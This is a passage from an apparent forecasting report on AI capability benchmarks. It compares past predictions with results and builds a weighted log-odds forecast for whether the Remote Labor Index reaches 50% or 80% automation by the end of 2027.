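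The record on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, was 18.8% in December 2025. In February, prices in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median of about 64% for the end of 2026 and only a 13% chance of 80% or more. By June, prices in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* implied a 99% chance of at least 80%. The two markets have slightly different rules. The first copies the survey's conditions, which exclude picking the best of several graded attempts and limit spending on the agent to what a person would cost, while the second uses the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard. But a change this large almost certainly means bettors had underestimated the pace of progress.

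Time horizons followed a similar pattern. In December 2025, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) implied a median of about nine hours and a 15% chance of 16 hours or more. By May, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* implied about 20 hours in February, and by June its prices implied a 96% chance that the best horizon would exceed 20 hours. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a copy of another survey question, put the median doubling time at about 3.9 months (119 days) in March, slightly shorter than METR's 131 days.

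| Forecast for 2026 | Central forecast | Evidence so far | Status on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), expert panel | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey | Already exceeded |
| 50% horizon by August, Manifold | 9 hours | At least 16 hours | Too low |
| 50% horizon, Planned Obsolescence | 24 hours | At least 16 hours in May | Open, probably too low |
| 80% horizon, expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Open, probably too low |
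| FrontierMath Tier 4, Manifold | 64% | 99% chance of 80% or more, June odds | Open, probably too low |
| Horizon doubling time, Manifold | 3.9 months | 4.3 months on METR's January suite | Open |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Planned Obsolescence | 169 | 162.5 on 1 September | Open, close to trend |

The open questions could still resolve unexpectedly. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite most of these forecasters had in mind, and it revised its tasks in November. Under the survey's rules, a new suite counts only if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty at each length. Epoch AI also changed its index in November, so whoever resolves a forecast of 169 has to decide which version to use.

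### What the record supports

*AI 2027* and Cotra mostly overestimated benchmark scores for 2025, but early forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. A forecaster who learned from 2025 to lower every forecast would have done worse in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), one forecaster describes making this kind of mistake. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, then came to expect it to be a decent amount faster. During 2025, the AI Futures Project also came to expect slower progress, but newly tested models and METR's larger task suite had helped reverse that change by the time of its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

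People who expected powerful AI soon were not better at forecasting benchmarks. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later (higher is better). The difference is tiny relative to the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). The first group tended to forecast higher scores, which helped on Cybench and hurt on SWE-bench Verified. Three AI Futures Project staff members, who came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, showed the same pattern. They did especially well on Cybench, but their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

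These comparisons rely on very few independent outcomes. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same general capability. If forecast errors on *n* benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent errors. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent errors. The correlation may be lower, since the 2025 errors went in both directions. But even five independent results would be too few to identify a reliably better group of forecasters.

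Both years also came after reasoning models had arrived and progress had sped up. Forecasters who extended the recent trend did well under those conditions. Nobody has yet tested these forecasters, or their trend lines, on agents' scores in a year when progress slowed sharply.

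## Combining the evidence into one forecast

If a forecaster extends a benchmark's trend and then raises the result because compute is growing fast, they count compute twice. Past scores rose partly because compute, algorithms and training tasks were improving, so the trend already includes their usual growth. The forecaster has reason to adjust the result only if these inputs will grow faster or slower than before.

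### Why steady growth cancels out

Suppose a score's log-odds, *L*, depend on several inputs:

*L* = *c* + β₁ ln *x*₁ + β₂ ln *x*₂ + …

Here *x*₁ might be compute and *x*₂ the efficiency of algorithms, and each β is how strongly the score responds to that input. If *g* is the natural logarithm of an input's yearly growth multiple, the log-odds rise each year by

*b* = β₁*g*₁ + β₂*g*₂ + …

This *b* is the slope that a forecaster fits to past scores. If the growth rates change to *g*′, the slope changes by

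*b*′ − *b* = β₁(*g*₁′ − *g*₁) + β₂(*g*₂′ − *g*₂) + …

An input that keeps growing at its old rate adds nothing to this sum.

Suppose compute accounts for half the slope and its growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. Since ln 2 is half of ln 4, compute's contribution falls from *b*/2 to *b*/4, and the whole slope drops by a quarter. If a benchmark score is 50% and has been rising by 2.0 log-odds a year, the one-year forecast falls from 88% to 82%. A forecaster who added compute's original contribution to a slope that already includes it would predict 95%.

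The formula treats the inputs as independent. If slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the slope would halve instead of dropping by a quarter. No one has measured compute's share for any agentic benchmark, so the value of one half is only a working assumption.

The formula needs changes in spending growth, but headlines usually report total spending. Epoch AI expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. That would be a record, but $1 trillion is only 30% more than the projection for 2026, and spending has recently grown by about 70% a year. These figures suggest that growth will slow unless the 2027 total is well above $1 trillion.

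Forecasters can also double count evidence by treating several methods as independent. A capability index and a benchmark's own trend often rely on the same few models, so a forecaster should not narrow the range much just because the two methods agree.

### Two lines through two scores

The rest of this section works through one forecast for the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the benchmark of 240 freelance projects. The question is whether the highest automation rate its makers publish by 31 December 2027 will be at least 50% (120 projects), and whether it will reach 80% (192 projects). The forecast covers the current projects and any agent and budget the makers choose.

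The record rose from 2.5% at the end of October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The forecast starts from the July score, with Claude Fable 5.2's later gain used as a final test.

Counting from mid-July, the two scores are 8.5 months apart, and the deadline is another 17.5 months away. The record rose by 13.3 percentage points, or 1.56 a month, so a straight line reaches 43% at the deadline. In log-odds, the record rose from −3.66 to −1.67, or 0.234 a month. Another 17.5 months at that rate brings it to 2.42, which is 92%.

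Both lines fit the two scores perfectly, but their forecasts differ by 49 points. The straight line assumes that agents will keep gaining about 19 percentage points a year. The log-odds line assumes that the odds of success will keep multiplying by about 17 each year, which produces small gains near zero and very large ones in the middle of the range. Two scores are too few to show which assumption is better. OSWorld's past scores favour the log-odds line, but most of the RLI is design and media work, which OSWorld barely covers.

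Other evidence also favours a smooth curve over sudden jumps. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks and found that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks at once. But their tasks were all text-based, so progress on video or 3D modelling could still be different.

### Correcting the slope

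The first score is older than it looks, because *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Manus, the agent that scored 2.5%, produced the vast majority of its deliverables in June 2025. Fable 5 came out almost exactly a year later. Newer agents in the original test, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than Manus, so the top score seems not to have risen over the summer. Spreading the gain over twelve months lowers the slope from 2.8 to 2.0 a year, about the same as OSWorld's, and lowers the forecast from 92% to 77%.

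The makers also changed the test conditions. In the original runs, sessions on the makers' own computer-use setup ended after an hour by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) judged that these runs probably understated what the models could do. The makers told Brand and Burnham that they had extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours per project, supplied over 30 professional applications and, where needed, a graphics processor, and had added a critic agent.

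No model on Scale Labs' leaderboard has a score under both the original and the July conditions, so any estimate of the change's effect is a guess. Opus 4.5 completed nine projects after the early upgrades, while Sonnet 4.5 had completed five before them. That is a difference of 0.6 in log-odds, but some of it must come from Opus 4.5 being the better model. Allowing 0.5 for all the changes together seems reasonable, though anything from 0.2 to 1.0 is plausible. Subtracting 0.5 lowers the slope to 1.5 a year and the forecast to 62%.

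Scaffolds will keep improving, so removing the whole 0.5 is slightly too much, but a change this large will be hard to repeat. Fable 5's spending limit was already $150 per project, and the median project cost its original client $200. The easiest mistakes to fix may also be gone. In the original tests, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. More time and a critic can often fix those problems, but poor quality, which affected 45.6%, probably needs a better model.

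The first score also represents only six projects. Starting the uncorrected log-odds line at the ends of that score's Wilson interval, 1.2% and 5.3%, would give forecasts of 98% and 69% respectively. That range overstates the uncertainty because the set of projects is fixed, but a few lucky or unlucky deliverables could still have changed the slope considerably.

The highest achievable score, or ceiling, is unknown. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives the benchmark a verdict of "Not enough info". The best evidence would be how often reviewers accept a second professional's work on the same projects, but the benchmark's makers have not published such a test. Some files are designed for programs such as Photoshop that do not run on the agents' Linux desktop. Mazeika and colleagues found that reviewers agreed on 94.4% of automation judgments, but suspect that agreement will fall as the work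 gets more complex. A ceiling of 90% would lower the uncorrected log-odds forecast from 92% to 84%.

Changes in the inputs matter less. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, and compute accounts for half the slope, the slope would fall by 17%. Because new chips take two or three quarters to affect released models, the slowdown might apply to only half of the remaining time. The corrected forecast would then fall from 62% to 58%. An equal acceleration, perhaps from better training environments for design work, would raise it to 66%. Neither change is clearly more likely, so the two possibilities widen the forecast without moving its centre.

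### A forecast through the capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial check on the scaffold correction, because the July scores came from similar conditions. Claude Opus 4.8 had an index value of 157.7 and scored 8.3%, while Fable 5 had 162.5 and scored 15.8%, a rise of 0.15 in log-odds per index point. Comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5, which scored 1.7% under the original conditions, also gives 0.15 per point after subtracting the 0.5 scaffold correction.

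At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, this implies a slope of 2.1 and a score of 80% at the deadline. Planned Obsolescence used the same kind of conversion for FrontierMath, where an index value of 169 corresponded to about 85%. The post lowered this to 80% because progress would probably slow near saturation.

The slope per index point is very uncertain. Comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 instead gives 0.27, and Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other two models. But index scores have kept rising. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. At 0.15 per point, an index score of 166 corresponds to an RLI score of about 24%.

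This forecast gives no weight to METR's time horizon, which relates agents' success to how long tasks take people, because that time is a poor predictor of success on the RLI. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success there does not fall as projects take people longer, and may rise slightly. Agents still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but take only minutes to finish some jobs that take people hours.

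### Weighting the methods

Each method gives a central forecast. The calculation below assumes that the log-odds of the actual score are normally distributed around that forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the central forecast has log-odds *m*, the chance of reaching a score with log-odds *k* is Φ((*m* − *k*)/0.8), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A score of 50% has *k* = 0, and a score of 80% has *k* = 1.39.

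| Method | Weight | Central forecast | Chance of at least 50% | Chance of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15% | 43% | 37% | 2% |
| Log-odds line, uncorrected | 15% | 92% | over 99% | 90% |
| Log-odds line, corrected for dates and scaffold | 35% | 62% | 73% | 13% |
| Capability index | 35% | 80% | 96% | 50% |
| **Weighted average** | **100%** | | **80%** | **36%** |

The weights are judgements. The corrected line and the index get the most weight because each deals with a known flaw in the two raw scores. The uncorrected line gets some weight because the corrections may be too large. The straight line describes most benchmarks poorly, but it covers the possibility that progress on visual work will be much slower than on code.

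Two further judgements lower both chances. The first is that the ceiling has a 60% chance of being close to 100%, a 30% chance of being 90%, and a 10% chance of being 80%. Refitting the methods with each ceiling reduces the chance of a score of at least 50% to 79%, and the chance of at least 80% to 28%. The second is that, because human review is slow and expensive, there is perhaps a 10% chance that the makers stop testing or replace the benchmark before a qualifying agent gets a score. Multiplying by 0.9 gives the final forecast, a 71% chance of at least 50% and a 25% chance of at least 80%. The median is about 66%, and the 80% interval runs from roughly 30% to 89%.

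A simulation would give the same result. It would draw a method according to the weights, then an error and a ceiling, and repeat this thousands of times. Simulation becomes more useful when the assumptions depend on each other, for example if the benchmark's makers are more likely to retire it when progress is slow.

Doubling the straight line's weight to 30%, with the others reduced in proportion, gives a 64% chance of a score of at least 50% and a 21% chance of at least 80%. Doubling the uncorrected log-odds line's weight instead gives 74% and 33%. The chance of at least 50% is therefore fairly stable, while the chance of at least 80% depends heavily on whether the early pace was real.

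### Checking the width against past errors

The spread should be at least as large as careful forecasters' past errors. In the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses, the median forecasts made about a year ahead for the four percentage-scored benchmarks had a root-mean-square error of 0.65 in log-odds. The RLI forecast extends 17.5 months beyond the last score. If errors come mainly from misjudging the slope, they grow in proportion to time, so the equivalent error is 0.65 × 17.5/12 = 0.95 in log-odds.

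The combined distribution is somewhat wider than that. Before the allowances for the ceiling and for the chance that testing stops, its standard deviation is √(0.83² + 0.8²) = 1.15, where 0.83 comes from disagreement among the methods and 0.8 from the errors around each method. The extra width is reasonable because the RLI's starting data are worse than those for most benchmarks in the survey, and because four past errors are too few to measure the typical error. Much larger errors also happen, such as the one of at least 1.1 that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts made on LiveCodeBench Pro.

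A forecaster who finds the range too narrow should increase the standard deviation in log-odds rather than add the same number of percentage points at each end. Raising the standard deviation of each method's errors from 0.8 to 1.2, for instance, makes scores below 30% and above 90% more likely while keeping all scores between 0% and 100%.

### Comparison with published forecasts

The only numerical forecasts on this question come from small prediction markets. In Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, prices from before the July scores implied a 2% chance of 2025, 9% of 2026 and 65% of 2027. These add up to a 76% chance by the end of 2027, three times this report's forecast.

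Manifold's market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is a closer comparison. It copies a question from AI Digest's 2026 survey, and its early prices implied a median of about 30% for the end of 2026. The four methods, weighted as above, also give about 30% for that date.

Going from 30% to 80% in one year would take a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, slightly faster than OSWorld scores rose in 2025. That is quite possible, but a 76% chance makes little allowance for a slower year or a low ceiling on scores. The market on the year also had only seven traders, and its prices implied an 11% chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026, compared with 4% in the larger market. Giving it a tenth of the total weight would raise the forecast from 25% to 30%. That would be defensible, but it is too much weight for such a small market.

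Brand and Burnham made a less precise forecast in February 2026. They compared the RLI, where the top score was then about 4%, with APEX-Agents (about 30%), which tests tasks from banking, consulting and law, and GDPval (about 74%), OpenAI's test of professional work. They thought it reasonable to expect the RLI to take the longest to saturate. That is compatible with the forecast here, in which an RLI score below 80% at the end of 2027 is three times as likely as one above it.

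### Scoring the forecast

The simplest score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*².

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives *f* = *q*. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating their true belief, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

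Any score of at least 80% is also at least 50%, so adding the Brier scores for these two thresholds gives a ranked measure that penalises forecasts more when they are further from the result.

| Final RLI score | Combined forecast (71%, 25%) | Straight line alone (37%, 2%) | Capability index alone (96%, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.25 |

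A forecaster can learn little from one result about whether 71% was right, since events correctly given that probability should fail to happen 29% of the time. But a forecaster who records each method's forecast in advance can compare the methods over many benchmarks and adjust their weights.

Scoring only at the two thresholds also discards information, because 51% and 79% count as the same result. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this by adding up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare a full distribution with a point forecast.

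### What should change the forecast by mid-2027

An official score for Fable 5.2 would be the best new evidence. For a record in mid-November 2026, the straight line predicts 22%, the corrected log-odds line 24%, the index 27% and the uncorrected log-odds line 32%. A forecaster can multiply each method's weight by exp(−*d*²/(2 × 0.4²)), where *d* is the difference in log-odds between its prediction and the actual score, and then rescale the weights so they add up to 100%. The 0.4 is a judgement about how much a single score can vary for reasons unrelated to the trend.

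The forecaster then restarts every method from the new score and reduces the margin of error around each forecast in proportion to the time left. The table's other assumptions stay the same.

| Official score for Fable 5.2 | Chance of at least 50% | Chance of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 8% |
| 26% | 76% | 21% |
| 32% | 84% | 37% |

A score of 20% would set a new record but still lower both probabilities, because the forecast already assumes rapid progress. A score in the low thirties would suggest that the early pace of progress was real.

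Running an old model under the July conditions would be almost as useful. If Sonnet 4.5 still completed about five projects, the scaffold correction would be too large, and the corrected line should move from 62% towards 77%. If it completed fifteen, the correction would be too small. Testing how often reviewers accept a second professional's work would check the ceiling in the same way, and it matters most for the chance of reaching 80%.

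The makers could also publish new Elo ratings, which set the human professionals at 1,000. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so an agent would need a rating of about 1,000 to match or beat the professionals on half the projects, and about 1,240 to do so on 80%. Manus started at 509. If ratings rise quickly while the automation rate stalls, that would suggest that agents are close to producing acceptable work on many projects.

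Other tests of work justify smaller adjustments to the forecast. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on its rubrics for real Epoch AI tasks. But a rubric gives partial credit, while an RLI client either accepts the work or rejects it. Scores from AI judges also need care. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge ranked the models well but overrated their work, so it can help show which model is ahead but not how close the record is to 50%.

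News about inputs should change the forecast only if it shows growth that differs from what is already built into the trend. If the Epoch index is near 177 in July 2027, it will have kept its recent pace, and the slope should not change. A value of 170 would mean the index had risen only about half as fast since mid-2026, which would be a good reason to lower the forecast even if spending had reached another record.
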